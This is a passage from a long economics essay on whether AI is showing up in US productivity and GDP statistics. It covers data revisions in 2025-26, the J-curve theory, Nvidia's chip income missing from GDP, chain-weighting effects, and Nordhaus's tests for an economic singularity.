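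The economists' forecast is too low for bottlenecks alone to justify. Their median forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who can move to other tasks, AI would need to make only about a tenth of tasks free to produce that gain. Yet in the rapid-progress scenario, AI has by then been better than people at most tasks for 20 years.

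The economists must therefore expect other obstacles, and they named several in their written answers. In a summary of the same name, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050 if AI progress was rapid, down from 62% now.

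Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it will arrive. Better AI models may therefore do little to bring the two sides of the bet closer until their effects show up in economic output.

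## US productivity growth in 2025 and 2026

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown faster since the pandemic than it did in the 2010s, and economists disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Productivity grew 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, was 53.0% that quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau has scheduled its next revision for 8 December 2026.

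### What the official figures cover

Output per hour rose only about 0.9% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The 3.6% figure is that pace extended over a full year, which multiplies any error in the quarterly figure by about four. The 2.1% rise over four quarters is a steadier measure.

Productivity has grown 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is also 2.2%, so recent growth looks high mainly because the 2010s were unusually slow.

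The figures cover businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. They leave out government and non-profit institutions, so even large time savings from AI in public schools or charity hospitals wouldn't affect the figures.

The labour share should fall if AI replaces workers, but the latest fall may have another cause. The bureau's indexes of labour costs and prices imply that the share fell from about 54% in the first quarter of 2026 to 53% in the third. Nearly two thirds of that drop came in the second quarter, when the prices businesses charged rose at an annual rate of 7.0% and hourly pay rose at 4.0%. The labour share falls when prices rise faster than pay, even without any automation. Oil and gas were expensive in 2026, which probably explains part of the rise in prices.

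Revisions also affect the labour share. The March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 53.8% for the end of 2025, then a record low. The Indeed Hiring Lab later reported 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. This higher figure was also a record low at the time, but only because the bureau had since revised the 2025 figure upward.

### Brynjolfsson's claim and the revisions

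In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the *Canaries* payroll study, argued in the Financial Times that AI had begun to raise US productivity. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. In his view, the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He acknowledged that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters. The Decoder also notes that he co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI.

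His argument relied on two new figures. The government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and GDP was on course to grow at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter, according to Fortune (2026). If fewer workers than first estimated had produced the same output, output per worker must have been higher.

The revision to jobs was too small to explain much of the increase. It removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of 1% of American employment, which could raise productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. Brynjolfsson's estimate was 1.3 points above the decade's average.

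The GDP figure was a running estimate that turned out to be much too high. The Indian business newspaper Mint reported that official data published later that month showed growth of only 1.4% in the fourth quarter, partly because of a government shutdown. Mint estimated that productivity had grown about 1.9% in 2025.

The official figures then changed several times:

| Period | First estimate | Next revision | November 2026 |
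|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Year 2025 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The early figures come from the March release, The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*, Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* and Quartz (2026). The quarterly figures, which are annualized rates, changed by as much as 1.6 percentage points. The annual figure changed much less and is now 2.3%, roughly halfway between Mint's estimate and Brynjolfsson's.

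US productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is the larger difficulty for Brynjolfsson's view that the gains from AI began to appear in 2025. If he is right, something else must have raised productivity even faster in 2024.

Still, productivity growth remains well above its pace in the 2010s, and some economists now see signs of AI's effect in the data. Alex Imas had written that the gains seen in studies of individual workers weren't yet visible in national statistics, but in March 2026 he updated *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* to say that newly revised data showed signs of gains from AI. This is compatible with his scepticism about double-digit growth, since an extra percentage point a year would be a large gain but still leave growth far below 10%.

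Brynjolfsson has also bet that productivity growth will average at least 1.8% in the 2020s. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, geekway expects him to win. After nearly seven years at 2.2%, growth of about 1% a year for the rest of the decade would be enough, so he could win even if AI contributed nothing.

### Data centres, imports and share prices

AI can raise output just because companies spend money on it. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 4% of GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Data center investment drives US economy growth*. The rest of GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%.

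Furman cautioned that the economy probably wouldn't have stalled without the boom. Some of the money, electricity and builders that went into data centres would have gone into other projects.

His calculation also doesn't subtract imports. Suppose an American company spends $100 on a server and $80 of that pays for parts made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $80, so GDP rises by only $20. Counting the full $100 as AI's contribution makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it is.

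The American accounts have no separate line for AI, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis notes, so economists have to add up categories such as software, data centres and computers. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, did this at the Federal Reserve and adjusted for trade. In the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, they estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts had reduced that contribution by 0.45 points. AI spending therefore accounted for about a third of growth, a large share but far from 92%. (The two figures cover different periods, and the Fed economists' categories also include ordinary office computers and software.)

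The boom also raises spending by lifting share prices. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate that rising wealth accounted for about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. People whose shares rise in value may eat out more often, which adds to GDP even if the restaurant doesn't use AI.

This spending affects productivity less directly than it affects GDP. Building a data centre adds hours of work as well as output, so it raises output per hour only if that work produces more per hour than the average. The larger effect on productivity comes later, when other workers use the equipment.

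### Immigration and the mix of jobs

Average productivity can also rise when the least productive jobs disappear. If 1% of workers leave, and they produced half as much per hour as the average, output per hour rises by about 0.5% even though the remaining workers are no more productive than before.

Mint argues that two things had this effect in 2025: tighter immigration policy, which removed workers from farming and construction, and a sharp decline in temporary employment. (The official figures above include construction but not farm work.) In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr describes growth in both jobs and the labour force as near zero over that year. A shortage of workers can therefore explain part of the weak hiring that Brynjolfsson took as a sign of productivity. A gap of two points or more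 between output growth and employment growth also isn't rare, and by Mint's count has occurred in nearly a third of years since 1950.

None of these sources measures how much the changing mix of jobs added to productivity growth. The effect is temporary, because it raises growth only while the mix is changing.

### Productivity adjusted for equipment and effort

Economists can separate the effect of additional equipment from that of better technology. Per hour worked, and leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the earlier formula for TFP becomes

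growth of output per hour = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital per hour

If capital's share of income is 40%, 3% annual growth in capital per hour adds 1.2 percentage points to productivity growth, even if TFP doesn't change. Economists call this capital deepening.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also adjusts TFP for how intensively businesses use their workers and machines, because otherwise a boom in demand would look like technological progress. A restaurant, for example, serves more meals per hour on a busy night even though its cooking methods haven't improved.

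The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that labour productivity has grown faster than adjusted TFP since 2022, which suggests that additional equipment explains much of the gain in labour productivity. The paper also uses a statistical model that sorts history into periods of high and low growth. At the end of 2025, the model put the probability of being in a high-growth period at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. A chart in Poleg's *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted*, with data to June 2026, still shows no sustained acceleration.

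Weak TFP growth is good evidence against large efficiency gains from AI so far, but weaker evidence about whether AI has displaced workers. So-so automation, where computing replaces workers at only slightly lower cost, raises output per hour but barely changes TFP. If widespread, it would therefore look like capital deepening, as would data centers that are training next year's models and haven't replaced any workers.

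### When the increase began and where it happened

The timing suggests that AI didn't start the acceleration. In an analysis published by the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson (2026) considers the jump in productivity early in the pandemic mostly a measurement problem. After that jump reversed, productivity grew about 2.2% a year starting in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Syverson notes that AI investment was still quite small then, while more people were changing jobs and starting businesses. He thinks AI could have contributed to the acceleration later but was probably not its only initial cause.

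Comparisons between industries also point to a small effect. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Kansas City Fed, finds that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the national change. Soto and colleagues also find faster growth in highly exposed sectors, such as information and finance, but those sectors were already growing faster. If AI were the cause, the gap between them and other sectors should have widened.

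Mint also estimated from usage how much AI could have added. The share of American working hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and studies in real workplaces find average gains of 15–30%. Multiplying the increase by the gain gives

1.6% × 15% ≈ 0.24% and 1.6% × 30% ≈ 0.48%

or roughly a quarter to half a percentage point of extra productivity growth. Mint considers this "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. It is still several times the contribution of a little over 0.1 points a year implied by the growth model of Korinek and colleagues, which assumes that people do only 1.4% of task instances with AI. Even the higher figure would explain at most about half of the 0.9-point difference between growth in 2025 and the average of the previous decade.

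In the Federal Reserve staff review, Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Partly because of what happened with earlier technologies, they still think large and lasting effects are likely once workers and firms learn to use AI better.

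### Electric motors and computers

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known case for such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned a long metal shaft near the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to place machines near the shaft and often stacked the work on several floors to keep the shafts short. Running one machine meant turning the whole system, and a broken belt or shaft could stop an entire department.

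The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before. The big gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

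Most owners had good reasons to wait. Their old buildings still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and few engineers or managers knew how to design the new kind of factory. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power stations opened.

Computers followed a similar pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a remark that *Why AI is raising worker productivity* applies to AI. Productivity growth then accelerated in the mid-1990s. According to Mint, much of the improvement came from retailers, who used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock, rather than from computer makers.

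In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, updated Solow's remark, writing that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026). He was unsure whether the gains from AI were delayed or would not come.

The San Francisco Fed's economists see a resemblance to the 1990s, because labour productivity also began to outpace TFP in 1996. When they ran their model with data only up to 1997, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was rising but uncertain. People at the time had even less information, because the figures had not yet been revised.

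These precedents show that a delay is possible, but not how likely it is, because electricity and computers are famous for eventually transforming production. A technology that spread widely and attracted a lot of investment but never did much for productivity wouldn't be an obvious choice for comparison.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson developed a theory of why productivity might look worse before it looks better. Firms that adopt a major new technology also have to retrain staff, redesign procedures and develop new products. These investments cost money now and pay off later, but the national accounts mostly don't record them. Their model accounts for this unmeasured investment, as MIT Sloan's *A calm before the AI productivity storm* explains.

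Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers to clean up old records, rewrite procedures and train colleagues to work with AI. In the third year they return to their normal work, and everyone is 15% more productive than at the start. The table lists the value of the reorganisation as $1 million a year, the output the firm gave up to do it.

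| Year | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured growth per worker | Growth with all output counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | 0 | | |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | $11.5 million | 0 | +28% | +15% |
| 4 | $11.5 million | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Measured productivity falls, stays low and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The measured gain in year 3 is too large because ten people have gone back to work that statisticians count. Measured TFP growth is further overstated because the firm now uses an asset that cost $2 million but isn't recorded as capital, so the return on it is counted as an improvement in technology that required no investment.

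Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that adjusting for the unmeasured investment that accompanied computers and software would raise American TFP in 2017 to about 16% above the official level. That difference had built up over decades, so it would add much less to growth in any one year.

In year 2 of the example, measured growth is correct even though the firm invests as much as in year 1, because unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. To hide one percentage point of productivity growth a year for three years, American firms would have to increase the time their staff spend on unmeasured investment by about 1% of all working hours each year. By the third year, it would take up 3% of working time, or more than an hour a week per worker. This is possible, but asking firms how their staff spend their time should reveal it.

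The J-curve also complicates Brynjolfsson's reading of 2025. US productivity growth showed no obvious dip before the supposed harvest, since it was already above its 2010s average in 2023 and 2024, though other causes could have hidden a dip. If the harvest has begun, the theory implies that measured growth now overstates the true gain, as in year 3 of the example.

### Whether AI should spread faster

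AI is in some ways easier to adopt than electric motors were. Most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection, so a firm can start using AI without constructing a building. AI can also do part of the reorganisation itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to an old database. Mint cites an estimate that the share of American workers who used generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025.

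A 2024 St. Louis Fed paper found that generative AI had spread through workplaces only about as fast as computers did after 1984, according to World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*. Computers sped up productivity growth roughly twelve years later. If AI takes equally long from ChatGPT's release, productivity growth would speed up around 2034.

People may also adopt AI quickly without relying on it much. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American executives and found that adoption is widespread but shallow, and that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. In another survey that Mint cites, executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

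Soto and colleagues point to the cost of fitting AI into a firm's existing systems, which cheaper models don't necessarily reduce. The claims office in the earlier example could have AI draft every letter in seconds, but a customer would still wait two weeks if the file sat in the same queue for a manager's signature. To shorten the wait, the office has to decide which claims need a signature and who is responsible when AI wrongly pays a claim. AI may help managers make those decisions faster, but regulators and staff also have to accept them.

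I would expect AI's effects to arrive faster than electricity's, but it is less clear that they will arrive faster than those of computers.

### How to tell a delay from a small effect

Economists have measured only a small effect of AI on productivity so far, which could mean either that the gains are delayed or that the effect will remain small. The best way to tell is to look at what happens inside firms after they adopt AI. If the gains are delayed, firms that adopted AI early and reorganised around it should pull further ahead of similar firms each year. If the effect is small, they should improve modestly soon after adoption and gain little more. Better-run firms may adopt AI first, so comparing firms by how long ago they reorganised would be more informative than comparing users with non-users.

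A J-curve delay also requires firms to be making unmeasured investments. Surveys could measure how many hours staff spend on retraining, redesigning procedures and connecting AI to other systems. If those hours were few and not increasing, the J-curve couldn't be making measured growth much lower than actual growth. Low investment might mean that the reorganisation hasn't started, but then the surveys would have to show an increase in these hours before the gains appeared.

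Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between sectors with high and low exposure to AI. The gains should also spread beyond the few industries that now account for most of them. An increase confined to companies that make chips or run data centres would be evidence of an investment boom. The precedent of the 1990s is a reason to look instead at ordinary businesses such as shops and insurers.

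Adjusted TFP should eventually accelerate too, if AI is making the economy more efficient as well as replacing labour with equipment. One good year wouldn't be enough evidence, because the figures are revised so much after publication. Several years of faster growth, strongest in the industries that had reorganised most, would be hard to attribute to immigration or construction. If AI use became deep and routine and none of this followed, the argument that the gains are only delayed would be much weaker, because firms would already have done the work that was supposed to be holding them back.

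## Chip income and other output that GDP misses

US growth figures can also look low because GDP leaves out some of what AI adds. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official statistics have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year because they miss most of the value Nvidia adds. If the company's profits kept growing at their recent pace, the understatement would reach almost two percentage points by the end of 2028.

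GDP also includes little or nothing for free services, and it can give less and less weight to goods that become very cheap.

### How a chip's value drops out

American investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year, and net imports of the same equipment have risen at nearly the same pace. Because GDP subtracts imports, the increase in investment appears to add roughly nothing to GDP. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs and his colleagues concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to US growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

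Epoch AI considers this incomplete, because part of the price of an imported server goes to Nvidia, an American company. Nvidia sends its designs to foreign contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan, which make the chips. Nvidia then sells the chips to foreign server makers, which sell finished servers to American data-centre owners such as Microsoft. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 for a chip and sells it for $40,000, and the server maker charges $50,000 for the finished server.

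| Entry in the US accounts | What it should be | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data-centre owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The $50,000 import includes the $30,000 that Nvidia added. Subtracting the full $50,000 would be correct if the accounts also recorded a $30,000 export when Nvidia sold the chip abroad, but no export category covers that sale. Customs records list only goods that cross the US border. TSMC doesn't pay for Nvidia's designs, so the accounts record no export of intellectual property. The category for goods that American firms buy and resell abroad excludes anything altered in between, and Nvidia's contractors turn bare silicon into packaged chips. Because the missing entry is an export, US GDP would also omit the $30,000 if the server went to a data centre in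 France.

Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple imports an iPhone at roughly the price it paid the manufacturer and adds its markup when it sells the phone in the United States, so GDP includes the markup. When Apple sells a phone abroad, its foreign affiliate usually sends the markup home as a payment for intellectual property, which counts as an export. Other American chip designers have the same gap as Nvidia, but they are so much smaller that including the next four would barely change the estimate.

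Trade data can't easily fill the gap. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), imports under the customs code for graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia is best known for, are far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. Many of the chips presumably arrive inside servers, which have a different code.

### From missing income to missing growth

Since nobody records the missing sales, Epoch AI uses the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States as a substitute. The gap averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. A constant gap would make the level of GDP too low but would have almost no effect on growth. What matters is how fast the gap widens:

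understatement of growth ≈ yearly increase in missing income / GDP

US GDP is about $31 trillion, so understating growth by 0.3 points means the missing income is rising by about $93 billion a year. If Nvidia's profits fell, GDP would exclude the fall too, and official growth would be too high.

The estimate assumes that Nvidia books the same share of its profits in the United States this year as last year. It could be too high if some chips enter the country at a price that excludes Nvidia's profit. It could also be too low, because operating income excludes what Nvidia pays its American staff to coordinate production. Epoch AI doesn't know which error is larger. GDP already counts the cost of designing a chip as investment in research, so that cost isn't part of the gap.

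The projection of 1.78 points for the end of 2028 is much less certain because it assumes that Nvidia's profits will keep growing exponentially. At today's GDP, it would require the missing income to rise by about $550 billion a year. Nvidia's entire pre-tax income in the United States was around $120 billion in the year to January 2026.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its productivity figures largely from GDP data, so they should have the same gap. Because the figures cover only about three quarters of the economy, 0.3 points of GDP growth becomes about 0.4 points of productivity growth. Productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 might therefore have been about 2.5%, rather than the reported 2.1%. However, the extra growth would come from a chip designer's profits, so it wouldn't show that AI had made anyone else more productive.

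Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes and should in theory equal GDP, does include Nvidia's American income. But it has larger errors, partly because people under-report what they earn. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9% *lower* than GDP, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the chip income that GDP misses.

### Official responses and the Israeli example

Epoch AI asked the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, to confirm its account. The bureau replied that information on such sales "is not collected on US customs documentation" and isn't available from other sources. The reply supports Epoch AI's explanation of the gap but doesn't confirm the figure of 0.3 points.

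International guidelines already call for counting these sales as American exports. The bureau considered the change in the 2010s but made no plans to introduce it. Besides lacking the data, it faced objections that counting goods made overseas as US exports would undermine efforts to promote manufacturing at home. The International Monetary Fund's 2025 guidelines are more explicit, but the bureau took five years to adopt the previous UN guidelines.

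Israel's GDP does include production abroad, much of it from an Israeli networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020. According to Globes' *Israel’s economy grew at 8% in Q3* (2026), Israeli GDP grew at an annual rate of 8% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 4% without production abroad. Over the preceding year, it grew 6.7%, or 2.8% without production abroad.

The economist Benjamin Bental told Globes in August that this output has nothing to do with employment in Israel or the productivity of Israeli workers. He still sees some logic in counting it, because it is a return on Israeli knowledge. His objection would also apply to the United States, where correcting GDP would make it a better measure of American income without improving it as a guide to how much work AI does. Israel deals with the problem by publishing growth both with and without production abroad.

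The gap also affects world output. Taiwan follows the international guidelines and counts only what Nvidia pays Taiwanese firms, so the value that Nvidia adds in the United States appears in no country's GDP. But an extra $93 billion a year is less than 0.1% of world output, far too little to matter for a threshold such as Christiano's four-year doubling, which requires growth of 19% a year. The gap can make growth look somewhat weaker than it is, but it couldn't hide a transformation, because the missing money appears in Nvidia's accounts.

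### Free services and work people do for themselves

GDP values a service at what people pay for it. If someone who used to pay an accountant $300 prepares the same tax return with a free AI model, GDP falls by $300. The accountant may find other clients, but until then AI has displaced paid work and lowered measured growth, even though the same return gets prepared. GDP already leaves out a large amount of similar unpaid work. EconoTimes' *Smith Says GDP Criticism Could Weaken Opposition to Trade and Immigration Limits* (2026) reports an estimate that American household work was worth $5.6–6 trillion in 2024.

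The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* argues that free services reduce measured productivity, because statisticians count the engineers' hours but no output. Its example is a few hundred Facebook engineers who provide free calls to about four billion people. The argument overstates the problem, because advertisers pay for many free services and pass the cost on in the prices of their own products, which GDP includes. But what advertisers pay may be far less than the calls are worth to the people who make them.

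Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, proposed a way to measure the benefits that GDP misses. They offer people money to give up a service for a time, and vary the amount to estimate the payment people would need. The experiments are "incentive-compatible", meaning that participants do best by answering honestly, for example because the researchers carry out some of the choices. GDP-B then adds the change in these benefits to ordinary GDP growth.

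Including Facebook adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to growth. Improvements in smartphones, valued partly through their cameras, add about 0.63 points, which is large compared with ordinary growth of 2% a year. The larger figure for smartphones suggests that falling quality-adjusted prices can matter more than free services.

Economists could apply the same method to AI. Suppose 100 million Americans used a free AI model and each would have to be paid $30 a month to give it up. The benefit would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.12% of GDP. Counting it in GDP would raise growth only in the year people started using the model, unless more people later used the model or it became more valuable to them.

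For GDP to miss ten percentage points of growth, unpriced benefits would have to rise by another $3.1 trillion every year, or about $9,000 per person in the country. Chatbots are unlikely to provide that, but a free cure for a common disease might, so GDP could miss an enormous improvement in people's lives. It is harder to see how unpriced benefits alone could cause GDP to miss a transformation of everything people buy and sell.

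The GDP-B figures also aren't directly comparable with GDP. GDP counts bread at its price, but most people would demand far more than that to go without it.

### When a good becomes too cheap to matter

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A fall like this affects growth figures because statisticians use prices to add up different goods. The AI researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with apples and brass in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021).

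In his example, people buy three units of each of two goods at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it. Output triples from $6 to $18 when measured at the old prices, but rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis now calculates growth between neighbouring periods with each set of prices and takes the geometric mean of the two results. It then links these means into a series, a method called chain-weighting. A comment on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* quotes the bureau's explanation that it would "in effect, use every year as a base year". In the example, chain-weighted output grows by a factor of √(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02, or 102%.

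The next table continues the example for five years. Each year the price of brass falls by another 90% and people buy five times as much, while nothing changes for apples.

| Year | Units of brass | Brass as a share of spending | Growth at last year's prices | Growth at this year's prices | Chain-weighted growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 33% | 200% | 36% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | 20% | 133% | 19% | 67% |
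| 3 | 375 | 11% | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 6% | 44% | 5% | 23% |
| 5 | 9,375 | 3% | 24% | 2% | 13% |

Brass production never slows down, but annual growth in chain-weighted output falls from 102% to 13% because spending on brass halves each year. After five years, chain-weighted output is 6.6 times its original size. Output measured at the original prices would be more than 1,500 times as large, and at the final prices only 3% larger.

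The weight of brass in GDP shrinks because its price falls tenfold while its quantity rises only fivefold. If people bought 20 times as much each year, brass would take up a growing share of spending and growth would speed up. As in the bottleneck argument, the outcome depends on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below one.

Wentworth applies the point to computers. US real GDP is about six times its 1960 level, although he thinks the equivalent of his laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. He concludes that over long periods, real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Its smooth growth would then be almost no evidence of whether AI will advance smoothly. He argues that GDP would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because the goods that hadn't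 become cheap would dominate it.

Chain-weighting weakens that last claim. In the table, output doubles in the first year, and Wentworth accepts that rapid growth in one sector can raise chain-weighted GDP for a few years before the sector's weight shrinks. A sudden jump in output should therefore show up in GDP at first if people spend a lot on the product, but might never show up if the product has a small share of spending.

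The low weight is partly justified, because people who already have plenty of brass don't value another unit much. Phil Trammell, a co-author of Epoch AI's Nvidia report, objects that old prices can also exaggerate change. If caviar became very cheap and cars ran on it, GDP measured at today's prices might grow enormously without the world looking strange.

The choice of prices can greatly change how much AI adds to measured GDP growth. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, an economist at the Bank of Canada, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, according to Exame's *O PIB da IA* (2026). They find that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by 2,271%, or almost 24-fold. If people had bought all of this output as final goods and the rest of a $31 trillion economy had stayed the same, GDP would have grown by 6.6% at 2024 prices,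 0.7% at 2025 prices and 3.6% with chain-weighting.

Almost none of this appears in official growth figures. Statistical agencies have no method for measuring such large quality gains, and firms use much of the AI they buy to produce other goods and services, so GDP doesn't count it separately. Much of the 24-fold increase comes from better algorithms, which make each dollar of computing produce more capable models, but buyers may not find the result 24 times as valuable.

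### Full automation with slow growth

Trammell argues that growth could stay slow even if machines did everything. In his example, people's well-being is ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is the amount of an old good and *y* the amount of a new one. Each doubling of the old good adds the same amount to well-being, while each unit of the new good adds as much as the one before.

At first only the old good exists, and GDP grows 2% a year. Full automation then arrives and makes the new good possible. Productivity in both goods grows at 30% a year, compounded continuously, for 14 years, by which time people consume 1 unit of the old good and 66 of the new one. After that, productivity in the old good grows 100% a year, but productivity in the new good stops growing. People continue to spend 1/67 of their income on the old good, so

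GDP growth = 100% / 67 ≈ 1.5% a year

The economy is vastly more productive than before automation, yet it grows more slowly. Unlike in the usual bottleneck argument, no human worker is holding it back. GDP-B wouldn't solve the problem, because the new good is at first just expensive enough that nobody buys it, so there is no unmeasured benefit when it appears.

GDP in this example would still grow 30% a year for 14 years first. But Trammell says the example can be extended with a series of new goods, each slow to improve at first, so that production of every good eventually grows quickly while GDP never does. Price weighting could then hide a transformation completely, which neither Nvidia's missing income nor free chatbots could plausibly do.

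He presents this as a possibility, but not as a strong reason to expect slow growth. New goods could also improve faster than old ones and raise GDP growth further. His practical concern is that governments may tie their plans to the wrong statistic. A universal basic income, for example, could start to grow once capital's share of income passed 80%, which could happen whether or not GDP had accelerated.

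## Stanford's twelve indicators of economic transformation

Instead of relying on a single statistic, a government can watch several that should all change if machines begin to drive growth. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, proposed six. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asked whether progress in information technology was about to set off ever-faster economic growth, and concluded that it was not. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab adapted his tests into a tracker of twelve indicators. On 1 July the lab rated the evidence of a transformation as strong for two indicators, mild for four and neutral for six.

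### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus published a first draft in 2015 and revised it several times. The figures here come from the 2017 revision, which uses the same six tests and defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

In his model, faster computers don't necessarily make the whole economy grow faster, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. As in the bottleneck argument, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution. Growth accelerates only if the elasticity between information and everything else is above one.

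Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more efficient each year. Growth stays moderate for decades and goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. Wages also grow extremely fast by then, although workers' share of income keeps shrinking.

| Test | Reason for it | Result in 2017 |
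|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one | Machines can replace labour without running into a bottleneck | Ambiguous: about one |
| Productivity growth is rising | This is the main prediction of the model | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Machines do more of the work | Positive: up about half a point a year since 2000 |
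| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Machines accumulate faster than output grows | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Computers and software replace other equipment | Positive, but slow |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | An acceleration could be hidden | Negative |

For the last test, Nordhaus looked at industries outside information technology. If statisticians were underestimating how much computers had improved, the output of businesses that use computers would seem to grow for no recorded reason. He found no broad pattern of this kind.

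He also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards whatever becomes cheaper. In American data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929, the categories whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time. This shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but it fits the evidence for an elasticity below one.

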